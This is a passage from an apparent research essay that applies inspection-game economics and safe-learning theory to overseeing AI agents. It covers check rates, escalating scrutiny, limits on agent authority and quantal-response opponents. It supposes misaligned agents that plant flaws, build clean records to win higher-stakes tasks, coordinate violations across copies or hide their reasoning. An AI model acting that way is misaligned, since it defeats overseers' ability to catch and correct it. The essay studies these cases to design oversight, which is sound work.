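Harrington assumed that a firm's record should decide when it enters the heavy group. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, instead worked out which two-group rule achieves a given compliance rate with the fewest inspections. Under her rule, the regulator never inspects the light group and moves firms from it into the heavy group at random. A firm leaves the heavy group as soon as it passes an inspection. Inspections in the light group would be wasted, since firms there violate anyway and a random draw can move them to the heavy group just as often as inspections would.

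For a compliance cost of 200, a maximum fine of 300 and a target of 31% compliance, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Share of periods with an inspection |
|---|---|
| The regulator announces heavy periods at random, whatever the firm does | 21% |
| Harrington's rule with the best settings | 16% |
| Friesen's rule | 9% |

Friesen also shows that neither rule saves anything when the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that always complies pays the same compliance cost in both groups, so it has no reason to avoid the heavy group. The expected fine in the light group must then be large enough to deter violations by itself. This is a serious limitation for an overseer who wants no planted flaws.

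Raymond (1999) objected that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their costs. Differences in cost can change which inspection rule works better. Suppose that complying costs half the firms 50 and the other half 200. Under Harrington's rule, with the settings of the laboratory test, both kinds violate in the light group and comply in the heavy one, so overall compliance is 31%, and the regulator inspects in 29% of periods. If it instead inspected every firm at a constant rate of 29% and fined violators 300, the expected fine would be about 88. The firms with low costs would always comply and the others never would, so overall compliance would be 50%. But if complying cost every firm 200, no firm would comply under the constant rate, while compliance under Harrington's rule would still be 31%.

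A harsher version of the model adds a third group for habitual offenders, from which no firm can escape. This greatly reduces violations if inspections are always right, but if they sometimes condemn a compliant firm, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. A macro-protocol that permanently restricts an agent after a few suspicious events has the same flaw. *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement* (Harford, 1991) showed, for a two-group model, that record-based rules can still be useful when inspectors make mistakes.

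### The laboratory test

In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had 114 students at Purdue University act as the firm. Each student chose 61 times between complying and violating, for real money, and knew the chance of inspection and the fine in each group. After every period, the game had a 90% chance of continuing, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9. They varied the cost of complying and the chance that a student in the heavy group would leave it after passing an inspection.

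| Cost of complying | Chance of release after passing | Predicted violations in the heavy group | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

The second row is the case worked out above, in which complying costs more than the expected fine. Students in the heavy group complied 63% of the time, compared with 11% in the light group. Leverage therefore worked, but the change was much less sharp than the model predicts. At a cost of 200, reducing the chance of release from 90% to 10% should have raised violations from 0% to 100%, but they rose only from 37% to 49%.

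With experience, the students' behaviour moved somewhat closer to the model. In the last three of their seven games, the violation rates in those two cases were 29% and 47%.

Cason and Gangadharan explain most of the remaining gap with a model of noisy choice, in which people usually pick the more profitable option but make more mistakes when the difference in profit is small. With a single noise level for all cases, the model predicted every violation rate to within 14 percentage points. Risk aversion did not help explain the results.

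In Harrington's model, the settings that require the fewest inspections leave a firm in the heavily inspected group only just preferring to comply. A firm whose choices are partly random would then comply only about half the time. A regulator should therefore make compliance clearly better for the firm, even though this requires more inspections.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) compared Harrington's and Friesen's rules with random auditing in another experiment. It found a trade-off between compliance and the number of inspections, and Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections than Harrington's. In both experiments the inspector followed a fixed rule and never misjudged a firm, so neither tested what happens when the people being inspected doubt the rule or are misjudged.

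### Air pollution in the United States

Field data show that regulators treat firms according to their records, but low fines alongside high compliance do not prove that leverage is the cause. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offers a rival explanation, in which the regulator tolerates violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose complying costs a firm 15 in each of two areas and the largest possible fine in each is 10. If the regulator punishes every violation, the firm violates in both areas and pays 20. If the regulator instead ignores violations in one area in return for compliance in the other, the firm complies there and pays 15.

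*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effect of basing enforcement of the US Clean Air Act on each plant's record. Its data cover 107,705 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. The Environmental Protection Agency and its state counterparts place each plant in one of three categories. A plant in the worst category, high priority violator, can leave it only by resolving all its outstanding violations.

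| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection each quarter | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine per quarter | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |

These figures alone can't show what the escalation achieves, because plants in the worst category may also commit more serious violations. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a structural model, which describes the decisions behind the data. They estimated how regulators respond to each kind of record, then assumed that a plant invests in cleaner equipment when this lowers its expected future costs. They looked for the costs of investment, inspections, fines and bad status that best reproduced the plants' behaviour. For the most common type of plant, an investment was as costly as a fine of about $450,000. They then used the model to calculate what the same plants would do under different fines.

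| Fines | Pollution damage per plant each quarter | Average fine per plant each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated under the existing policy | $1.53 million | $320 |
| Same for all violators, total fines unchanged | $4.04 million | $320 |
| Same for all violators, damage unchanged | $1.53 million | $1,980 |
| Doubled for high priority violators | $1.48 million | $360 |

Without escalation, if total fines stayed the same, damage would rise by 164% and the share of plants in the worst category would rise from 1.4% to 31%. Fines would have to rise by 519% to prevent any increase in damage. Doubling the heaviest fines would reduce damage by only about 3%, which suggests that the existing escalation already achieves most of what heavier fines could.

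This kind of estimate assumes that plants make decisions as the model describes. No regulator removed the escalation and measured the result. The model comes close to the observed pollution and compliance rates, but it was fitted to the same data, and its average fine of $320 is well above the actual $180. Without escalation, fines would clearly have to rise, but the amount is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of $1,465 to $6,750 for the fines needed.

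The estimate is also limited as evidence about adaptive checking, because inspectors continued to visit plants with bad records more often in every scenario. Blundell and colleagues changed only the fines and, in the scenarios without escalation, removed the direct cost to a plant of being a high priority violator. The 164% therefore measures the value of escalating penalties, not what would happen if regulators inspected every plant equally often.

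The study does bear on Raymond's objection, because escalation was more valuable when plants differed. In a 2019 draft, Blundell and colleagues found that removing escalation would raise damage by about 21% if all plants had the same costs and 167% if their costs varied. Unknown costs can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for record-based rules, depending on which firms the regulator faces.

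### Randomised security schedules

Police at Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals use the security games described earlier to set their schedules. Both systems rely on security experts to estimate how good or bad each possible attack would be for each side (Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, 2009, *Security Applications*).

A game for the air marshals can require hundreds of thousands of estimates, though the researchers found ways to derive many of them from a smaller set. The airport police can change a schedule when they have new intelligence. They rarely do, but the option helped persuade them to accept the system. Frequent changes would move the actual probabilities away from the calculated ones.

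It is much harder to tell whether the schedules deter attacks. The airport police reported more arrests for offences such as drug violations and concealed firearms after adopting the system. The random checkpoints may have caught more offenders, but successful deterrence would eventually reduce arrests, and most people carrying drugs are not planning an attack. Pita and colleagues point out that security agencies are reluctant to release data, that leaving some travellers with weaker protection for an experiment would be unethical, and that the number of planned attacks changes for unrelated reasons. They rely instead on expert opinion, simulations, laboratory games and whatever statistics the agencies provide.

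Even complete data would provide little evidence about whether the schedule prevents rare attacks. Suppose that an airport without the schedule would suffer a serious attack once every 20 years on average. The probability of ten years without an attack would be 61% if the schedule had no effect and 78% if it halved the risk, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. If the schedule had no effect, it would take 60 years for the probability of seeing no attacks to fall below 5%. If attackers chose a different airport instead, the schedule would look successful without making the country safer.

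Frequent offences are easier to study than rare ones. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists later systems that schedule patrols against fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro and poaching in Uganda. A change in the number of these offences could show up within months. A software company can likewise measure how its checks affect common shortcuts, but years without a disastrous planted flaw would be weak evidence that the checks had prevented one.

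### What replaces the fine

An overseer cannot fine an AI agent, and leverage in Harrington's model can only multiply an existing penalty. If both fines are zero, violating costs the firm nothing in either group, so it has no reason to avoid the heavily scrutinised one.

What the overseer can take away instead, as in the inspection games, is access to future work. Suppose that each block of honest work in the useful mode is worth 1 to the agent, and that a block in the cautious mode is worth nothing. The company checks 10% of blocks in the useful mode and moves the agent to the cautious mode after any violation it finds. The agent keeps whatever it gained from the violation. The table shows the largest gain that the threat of losing access would deter:

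| Time in the cautious mode | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 20 blocks | 0.79 | 1.8 |
| Permanent | 0.9 | 9.9 |

Restricting access has one advantage over the fines in Harrington's model. A firm that always complies loses nothing by entering the heavy group, but an agent that values its freedom loses something when moved to the cautious mode, even if it never misbehaves there. The threat of that move can therefore deter violations in the useful mode too, which makes full compliance possible.

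The threat is weak, however, if the agent values a single violation as much as many blocks of honest work, and it disappears if the agent doesn't value honest work at all. The company also can't observe how much the agent values access, whereas pollution regulators could at least estimate what cleaner equipment would cost a plant. And if the agent is only waiting for higher stakes, the threat merely delays the harm.

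Rewards might give the agent more reason to comply. Henderson's *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* reports an online experiment with people in which a small chance of a large reward for honesty was effective when combined with punishments, while small rewards had no effect or backfired. An overseer could grant the agent extra access when a random check finds good work. But this would again help only if the agent wanted the access, and it would give a misaligned agent more opportunities to cause harm.

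Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1993 experiment on tax audits in which catching a cheat led to audits of either future or past years. Audits of future years produced less compliance, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly until the extra scrutiny ended. Regulators usually can't measure a factory's emissions from last year, but a company can keep everything an AI agent writes and reread it after finding one planted flaw. Rereading raises the chance of finding earlier flaws, though it cannot undo harm they have already done.

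The agent may also respond by making its work harder to check. Heyes describes how firms can do this, for example by adding harmless equipment that uses up an inspector's time. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage such tactics, while more thorough ones discourage them. An agent could write long or confusing code, so a company might do better to check fewer changes more carefully. The company could also refuse any change that a reviewer cannot understand.

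### Many copies of one agent

In Harrington's model, each firm makes its own decision and has its own record. A company may run 1,000 copies of the same AI model, and if they are misaligned, they may share aims and reach the same decision without communicating. Dodge's plan then provides much less protection. If the company checks a tenth of changes and all 1,000 copies plant a fault at the same moment, about 900 faults get through before it can react, compared with an average of nine when a single agent plants them one after another.

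The company also has to decide whether the copies share a record, so that catching one restricts them all. If it permanently restricts only the copy it catches, the largest gain per violation that it can deter is 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9, as in the table above. If it restricts every copy after catching one, a single violation puts the future access of all 1,000 at risk, and only a gain of more than 900 would justify it. But if all the copies violated together, the company would almost certainly catch at least one, and each copy would lose future access worth 9. Violating together would therefore pay if each violation gained more than 9, so a shared record raises the limit from 0.9 to 9.

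Shared records make false alarms much more disruptive, because each alarm would restrict every copy. If an honest copy triggers a false alarm on one block in 10,000, then 1,000 copies have about a 10% chance of triggering at least one in each round of work. The company could pause the copies briefly while people investigate an alarm, and restrict them for longer only if the flaw looks deliberate.

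Copies of an agent also lack the variety that made the American plants respond gradually. When a regulator sets its fines slightly too low, the plants with the highest costs violate, but most of the others still comply. If a company slightly underestimates what a violation is worth to its agent, every copy may find violating worthwhile at the same time. But the company learns faster than the regulator, because a deliberate flaw in one copy's work is strong evidence about all the other copies, while a violation at one plant is weak evidence about other plants.

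## What can be done when the first harmful act may be catastrophic?

A rule that tightens scrutiny only after bad behaviour is acceptable when each harmful act is small, because the overseer can restrict the agent before much harm builds up. But it is little use when the first harmful act does most of the damage.

### Concentrated and diffuse harm

Suppose the software company checks a tenth of its agent's acts before they take effect. It blocks any harmful act it finds and then stops using the agent. A misaligned agent that keeps doing harm of size 1 gets nine acts through on average before a check catches one, so the expected loss is 9. If the agent instead makes a single attempt at harm of size 1,000, it succeeds 90% of the time, and the expected loss is 900. To reduce that loss to 9, the company would need a check rate *q* that satisfies

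(1 − *q*) × 1,000 = 9, so *q* = 99.1%

| Share of acts checked | Expected loss from repeated acts of size 1 | Expected loss from one act of size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 900 |
| 50% | 1 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 100 |
| 99.1% | 0.009 | 9 |

Catching a small harmful act also prevents all the later ones, because the company stops using the agent. When the harm comes in a single large act, there are no later ones to prevent, so each extra percentage point of checking reduces expected loss by only 10 units.

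Even the 99.1% figure assumes perfect reviewers. If reviewers miss 40% of flaws, reading everything still leaves an expected loss of 400. Six reviewers who each read everything would reduce this to about 4 if their mistakes were independent, but people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The checks must also happen before the act takes effect, and in the company's useful mode they do not.

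*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes low-stakes AI safety settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes ones, where the aim is to avoid the worst failures. Dodge's sampling plan meets the low-stakes aim.

### Limiting what the agent can affect

If the company can't make a catastrophic act improbable enough, it can try to limit the harm any single act can do. Suppose the limit is 1 unit. An agent that wants to do 1,000 units of harm then needs 1,000 acts, and on average the company catches it after nine. Checks handle this kind of diffuse harm much better than harm concentrated in one act.

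In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the limit on an agent's actions can represent restrictions on what it may spend, which tools it may use or what it may authorise. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) proposes fitting such limits to the job, so that a system that summarises code has less authority than one that edits it. For an insulin delivery system, this could mean letting software search for security flaws automatically while keeping decisions that affect patients separate. The paper also proposes giving a system less authority when there is less evidence about it.

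A simple calculation shows how much it should narrow. Suppose honest work on a task is worth 1, a misaligned agent would use the task to do harm *H*, and the company checks a tenth of tasks. If *c* is the company's credence that the agent is misaligned, giving it the task is worthwhile when

(1 − *c*) × 1 > *c* × 0.9 × *H*

| Credence that the agent is misaligned | Largest harm a task should make possible |
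|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 110 |
| 0.1% | 1,110 |

The company could therefore use its credence to choose which tasks to give the agent and how closely to check them. It should be careful about allowing higher-stakes tasks after a long clean record, since a patient misaligned agent would build that record to get them.

The limit must also cover everything that can go wrong before the company can react, including harm from many copies of the agent acting at once.

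### Between trust and distrust

Fudenberg and Liang also work out how much benefit an overseer gives up by limiting harm, using a model in which an AI advises doctors. The doctors choose which patient attributes the AI may use, and the AI reports how the need for treatment varies with them. The doctors treat a group of patients if the report implies that at least half of them need treatment. They gain 1 for each treated patient who needed treatment, lose 1 for each treated patient who didn't, and get 0 for each untreated patient. A misaligned AI can lie, but its report must match the overall share of patients who need treatment, which the doctors already know.

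In the earlier example, where 25% of patients need treatment, isolating 1% of patients capped both mistreatment and benefit at 1%. More generally, an attribute that isolates a share *q* of patients, up to 25%, gives an average payoff per patient of *q* at best and −*q* at worst. These pairs form a frontier, along which the doctors can't improve one payoff without worsening the other. The frontier runs from distrust, where the AI gets no information and both payoffs are 0, to trust, where the best payoff is 0.25 and the worst is −0.25.

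Doctors who care only about the average result have an expected payoff of (1 − *c*)*q* − *cq*, or (1 − 2*c*)*q*, so they should trust the AI fully if *c*, their credence that it is misaligned, is below 50% and give it nothing if *c* is above 50%. An intermediate limit makes sense for doctors who refuse to risk more than a certain amount of harm. If they will accept mistreating at most 10% of patients, they can choose attributes that isolate no more than 10% in total, in one group or several.

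The threshold is 50% only if a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong treatment did 99 times as much harm, the threshold would fall to 1%, the same as for the useful mode in the earlier example.

The trade-off is worse when close to half of patients need treatment. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the doctors choose an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this. The doctors treat that group and get 0.4.

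In the worst case, the smaller group again contains exactly the patients who need treatment, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody in that group needs it and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with the share of patients the doctors know need treatment. They treat the entire larger group, none of whom need it, and get −0.6.

The doctors can prevent this by choosing an attribute that isolates slightly less than 20% of patients. To get the larger group treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of it, or more than 40% of all patients, needed treatment. The doctors know that claim is false, so the AI can affect only the smaller group. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point.

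| Share of patients isolated | Best payoff | Worst payoff | Best choice if the credence in misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (distrust) | 0 | 0 | above 50% |
| Just under 20% (hedge) | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 33% and 50% |
| 40% (trust) | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 33% |

Moving from the hedge point to full trust adds 0.2 to the best payoff but takes 0.4 from the worst.

A hedge point of this kind exists when between one-third and two-thirds of a group need treatment, and it leaves the AI less influence as that share approaches 50%. The hedge lets the AI affect up to 30% of the group if 65% need treatment, but only up to 4% if 52% do. As doctors become more suspicious, they should therefore hedge first in the 65% group, once their credence that the AI is misaligned passes 12.5%, and in the 52% group only when it reaches about 48%.

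Doctors can do better if they also know how much an attribute could reveal. Suppose that 25% of patients need treatment and the doctors think the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, so the original frontier offers them no expected gain. They then find an attribute that might identify patients who certainly need treatment but can't reduce anyone's probability of needing it below about 13%. Isolating 13% of patients now gives a best payoff of 0.134 and a worst payoff of −0.098. The worst case is milder because even a misaligned AI must direct some treatment to patients who need it.

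### Which decisions to delegate

Fudenberg and Liang start from a single kind of decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask which kinds of decision a person should delegate at all. Their answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and which options and problems are available to it (its reach).

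Herrmann and colleagues prove that willingness to delegate every decision to an agent requires nearly perfect alignment with that agent. Suppose Alice could learn exactly what her agent Bob believes and values. Delegating everything to him is rational only if she would then share his preferences between options. If she still preferred one option and he did not, he could choose wrongly between the two, and delegating everything would include that decision. The theorem assumes that the set of possible decisions is sufficiently rich and that Alice and Bob both maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues also argue that opaque AI systems would make the problem harder.

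Delegating only some decisions can be rational with much less agreement, because the benefit of Bob's knowledge may outweigh the harm from his misalignment. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so Alice would earn 2 on average by always opening it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides. If he shared Alice's values, this would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob values every payoff either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice does, with equal probability. As a result, he sometimes opens a box when Alice would be better off leaving it closed, or the reverse, and her average falls to 1.92. Alice therefore does better by deciding for herself, though she would gain from delegating to a slightly better-aligned Bob.

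In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can choose among only three kinds of box, while Bob can also choose two better kinds. Alice averages 0.67 and Bob averages 1.9. Alice could pay Bob a fee of 1 per box and still gain by delegating, even though the fee gives him an interest opposed to hers.

Giving Bob more access can also make delegation much worse. If he had access to a sixth kind of box, equally common, and used it to make Alice lose 100, her average before the fee would fall to about −15. She would do best to delegate the other five kinds and keep that one from him. A company makes the same choice when it lets an agent write internal reports but not change payment code.

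Herrmann and colleagues also consider a person who learns from experience whether to delegate. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning method settled on the best policy. They warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

### Learning when mistakes are irreversible

Most theories of learning assume that a learner can recover from any mistake. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a problem called "Heaven or Hell", where this assumption fails. One untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and without further information the learner can only guess which is which. They point out that some common performance measures miss this failure because they compare the learner's choices with the best ones available from wherever it has ended up. A learner in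 Hell gets a perfect score, since nothing it does there affects its reward.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let the learner choose on each task between abstaining, which earns 0, and following its usual policy, which earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. They assume that the usual policy does well on the most familiar tasks and that its results change gradually as tasks become less familiar. Under these assumptions, a learner that always acts on its first task, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss.

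Caution does not solve the problem if every task is very unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 such tasks, and the usual policy is equally likely to earn 1 on every task or lose about 1,000 on every task. A learner that always abstains gives up 500 on average, while one that acts even once loses about 500 on average from that attempt. The learner also learns nothing by abstaining, just as an overseer learns nothing from a cautious mode in which both types of agent behave alike. Liaw and Plaut's method acts only on tasks that are close enough to familiar ones and where earlier results have not shown that acting is harmful.

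Another approach is to let the learner ask a mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each action some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks compound quickly, so an action that is 99.9% safe has only a 37% chance of never causing a catastrophe when repeated 1,000 times.

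They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of tasks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof uses many kinds of task, where advice about one kind doesn't help with the others. Suppose a million tasks are spread evenly over 10,000 kinds, and the learner asks 1,000 times. Its questions cover at most 1,000 kinds, so it must guess on at least 90% of the tasks, and it guesses wrong on half of those. If each wrong guess has a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe on all the tasks is about one in 77,000.

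The learner can avoid this under four further assumptions:

- The mentor's own choices are almost always safe, since the guarantee only says that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor.
- An action that the mentor recommends in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case.
- The mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn.
- The learner can measure how much a new case differs from those it has already asked about.

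In familiar cases, the learner then follows what it has learned, and in unfamiliar ones it asks for help. As the number of tasks grows, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of tasks on which it asks for help both approach zero. The 2025 paper extends the result to learners that must also earn a high reward, in settings where one action can permanently change what is possible later.

The share of tasks that need the mentor may fall very slowly. Under the bound in the 2025 paper, halving that share takes 16 times as many tasks if each case is described by one number, and about four million times as many if it is described by ten. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs to recognise unfamiliar cases perfectly, which is still a major open problem. They expect that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the need for the mentor's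 help.

All these results concern a learner that lacks knowledge but follows the rule for acting safely. A misaligned agent would not ask for help before causing a catastrophe, so the overseer would need separate software to decide which tasks go to a person. If this software could verify that the agent took the recommended action, it could still assume that the action is safe in similar cases, because that is a fact about the world and the mentor. Liaw and Plaut's assumption about gradual change is harder to keep, because it concerns the policy that carries out the task. A misaligned agent could do one task well and deliberately cause a disaster on another that looked almost identical.

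### What the limits cost

Limiting an agent's influence reduces the benefit to the overseer even if the agent is aligned. In the treatment example, where 25% of patients are in need, an aligned AI with full information could help all of those in need. Capping its influence at 1% of patients reduces that benefit by 96%.

The company loses much less of the agent's work if only a few tasks are dangerous and the company can recognise them. Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks a day, and 20 of them could each allow harm of 1,000. If people do those 20 instead, the company loses 2% of the agent's work.

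The company could also let the agent do the 20 dangerous tasks and have six people read each result before release. That takes 120 readings a day, not much more than the 98 needed to check a tenth of the other tasks. Checking all 1,000 tasks this way would take 6,000 readings a day. If 400 of the tasks were dangerous, the company would have to give up 40% of the agent's work or pay for 2,400 readings a day.

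### Dangerous tasks that nobody recognises

A company can keep dangerous tasks from an agent only if it knows which ones they are. Suppose its screening finds 95% of the 20 dangerous tasks each day. The agent still receives about one a day, and a misaligned agent needs only one that it recognises as dangerous. With a 10% check rate, the expected loss is again 900, so the screening delays that loss by about a day.

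Dangerous tasks don't always look unfamiliar. A short change to the login code may look like hundreds of earlier changes and still expose every customer's account. If only unfamiliar tasks were sent to a person, nobody would review that change.

In *Learning with Catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) considers a system that must avoid even one catastrophe. Before the system acts in the world, a judge can examine its behaviour in imagined situations and mark anything catastrophic, so that training can correct it. A human can judge a weak system, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. Christiano therefore proposes using as the judge a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system being trained. An overseer would then also need a reason to trust the AI on that team.

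Limiting an AI's direct access has a similar weakness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends separating an AI's ability to analyse a problem from its authority to act, but notes that people and other software can turn its output into actions. If an engineer makes a code change that an agent recommended without understanding it, the agent has in effect made the change itself. The separation protects the company only as well as the engineer can judge the recommendation.

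Some limits work even if nobody recognises the danger. A company can release every change to 1% of its customers first, which resembles the attribute that isolates 1% of patients. This caps the harm from an unknown flaw if the flaw becomes apparent before the full release, but a planted flaw might stay inactive until then. The comparison also depends on the harm staying within the group. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the loss from mistreating one patient is at most 1 and affects nobody else, whereas a flaw in one customer's account might give access to every other account.

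Limiting the size of each act also leaves the agent free to do many small ones. The company catches it after an average of nine acts only if reviewers recognise an act of size 1 as harmful. If they don't, the agent can do 1,000 units of harm in 1,000 acts, even if the company checks every one.

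## Is a hostile, fully strategic opponent the right model of an AI?

In most of these models, the agent has fixed aims, plans well and knows the overseer's rule. In the zero-sum games, it also gains exactly what the overseer loses. Few of the models need all four assumptions, and each assumption serves a different purpose.

| Assumption | What it lets the overseer do | What goes wrong if it is false |
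|---|---|---|
| Stable aims | Treat past behaviour as evidence about future behaviour | A clean record may reveal little about the next task |
| Competent planning | Predict the agent's response from its payoffs | The agent may violate even when violating does not pay |
| Knowledge of the rule | Deter violations by announcing a check rate | An agent that underestimates the rate violates anyway |
| Opposed payoffs | Compute a guarantee without knowing what the agent wants | The guarantee holds, but the overseer may pay for protection it does not need |

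Deterrence works only on an agent that knows the rule, responds to it sensibly and still values what it would lose. The guarantee in the two-change game holds even if the agent is confused, misinformed or has a different goal every night.

### A guarantee without a theory of aims

This independence is the main argument for planning against the worst case. An overseer who designs checks around one suspected aim, such as tampering with payments, is vulnerable if the agent has a different aim.

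The argument gets stronger as other evidence about an AI's aims gets weaker. One way to find out whether an agent is plotting is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

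Worst-case planning also prepares an overseer for agents that do not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. Developers' own risk estimates can also rise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had become less certain after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

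### What the guarantee costs

A policy that is best against a hostile agent can be a poor one against an agent that merely makes mistakes. In the earlier two-task example, an undetected flaw causes a loss of 10 in the first task and 4 in the second, and the company can check only one of them. The worst-case plan checks the first task with probability 5/7. If the agent is honest and its one flaw is an accident that is equally likely to be in either task, the company does better by always checking the first.

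| Chance of checking the first task | Expected loss from an accidental flaw | Expected loss from a hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5/7 (worst-case plan) | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 2 | 4 |

If the company expects one flaw either way, it should always check the first task unless it thinks the chance of a hostile agent is above 3/7 (about 43%). A company that can't settle on a probability could instead set a limit on its expected loss in the worst case. If that limit is 3.2, it can check the first task 80% of the time and recover part of what the worst-case plan gives up.

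Some researchers now think a hostile agent is unlikely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he expects current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article itself, however, argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

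Optimism of this kind lowers the credence, but the right amount of caution also depends on the stakes. When one bad day cancels out 99 good ones, the useful mode is the better choice only if the credence is below 1%, so an optimist at 2% would still choose the cautious mode. Garriga-Alonso bases his optimism on the argument that developers can fail at alignment many times, survive and learn from their mistakes. If he is right, a bad day does less harm and the threshold rises, but his argument fails if the first failure could be catastrophic.

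### Opponents who make mistakes

Security researchers faced a similar question when they went from protecting airports to protecting wildlife parks. Sinha and colleagues explain that one cannot expect poachers to be completely strategic, and that many urban criminals act on opportunities instead of detailed plans. Researchers therefore model these opponents as boundedly rational, meaning that they do not always find the best option.

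The most common is quantal response, a model of noisy choice like the one that fitted Cason and Gangadharan's students, in which better options are only more likely to be chosen. In one version, the chance that an attacker picks a target is proportional to

e<sup>*wc* + *a*</sup>

where *c* is the chance that a defender covers the target, *a* is its attractiveness, and *w* is a negative number that measures how strongly protection puts the attacker off. Suppose *w* is −4 and two tasks are equally attractive, but the overseer checks one 25% of the time and the other 75%. A perfect planner would always attack the less protected task. This attacker does so 88% of the time.

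The same idea changes the inspection game considerably. There the agent gains 1 from a missed violation and loses 9 from a caught one, so at a check rate of *q*, violating is worth 1 − 10*q* more than complying. Under quantal response, it violates with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−λ(1 − 10*q*)</sup>)

where λ measures how reliably it picks the better option. At λ = 0 it tosses a coin, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect planner. The overseer still loses 1 for each check and 100 for each missed violation.

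| λ | Violation rate if the overseer checks 12% | Overseer's loss at 12% | Best check rate | Overseer's loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 39.7 | 70% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 12% | 10.6 | 19% | 0.20 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.12 | 11% | 0.11 |
| Perfect planner | 0 | 0.12 | just over 10% | 0.10 |

The perfect planner is the easiest opponent in the table to deter. It complies whenever compliance is even slightly better for it, while an erratic agent needs compliance to be much better. Assuming a flawless opponent is therefore not cautious for an overseer who relies on deterrence.

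To choose the best check rate, the overseer has to know λ. Park rangers can estimate such numbers from records of past poaching, but an overseer of AI has few confirmed cases of deliberate sabotage to learn from. Sinha and colleagues also describe more cautious models that cover many possible response patterns at once. The weakest such assumption is that the agent is at least as likely to choose a better option as a worse one. In the inspection game, that still allows a violation rate of 50% however heavy the penalty. The overseer's best policy is then to check every task, so deterrence doesn't reduce the number of checks unless the overseer knows more about how reliably the agent plans.

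An agent can also plan perfectly from false beliefs. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) model an agent that learns from the results of its own actions but can consider only a limited set of beliefs about the world. It adopts the belief that best fits its experience and acts on it, which produces the experience it learns from next. Bad behaviour can persist if the experience it produces keeps leading the agent to beliefs that justify it.

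Suppose the agent in the inspection game cannot believe the catch rate is above 5%. At that rate, violating seems to be worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so it violates. If the overseer actually catches 50% of violations, the agent's closest possible belief is still 5%, and it keeps violating. More checks would stop more of the harm but would not deter the agent.

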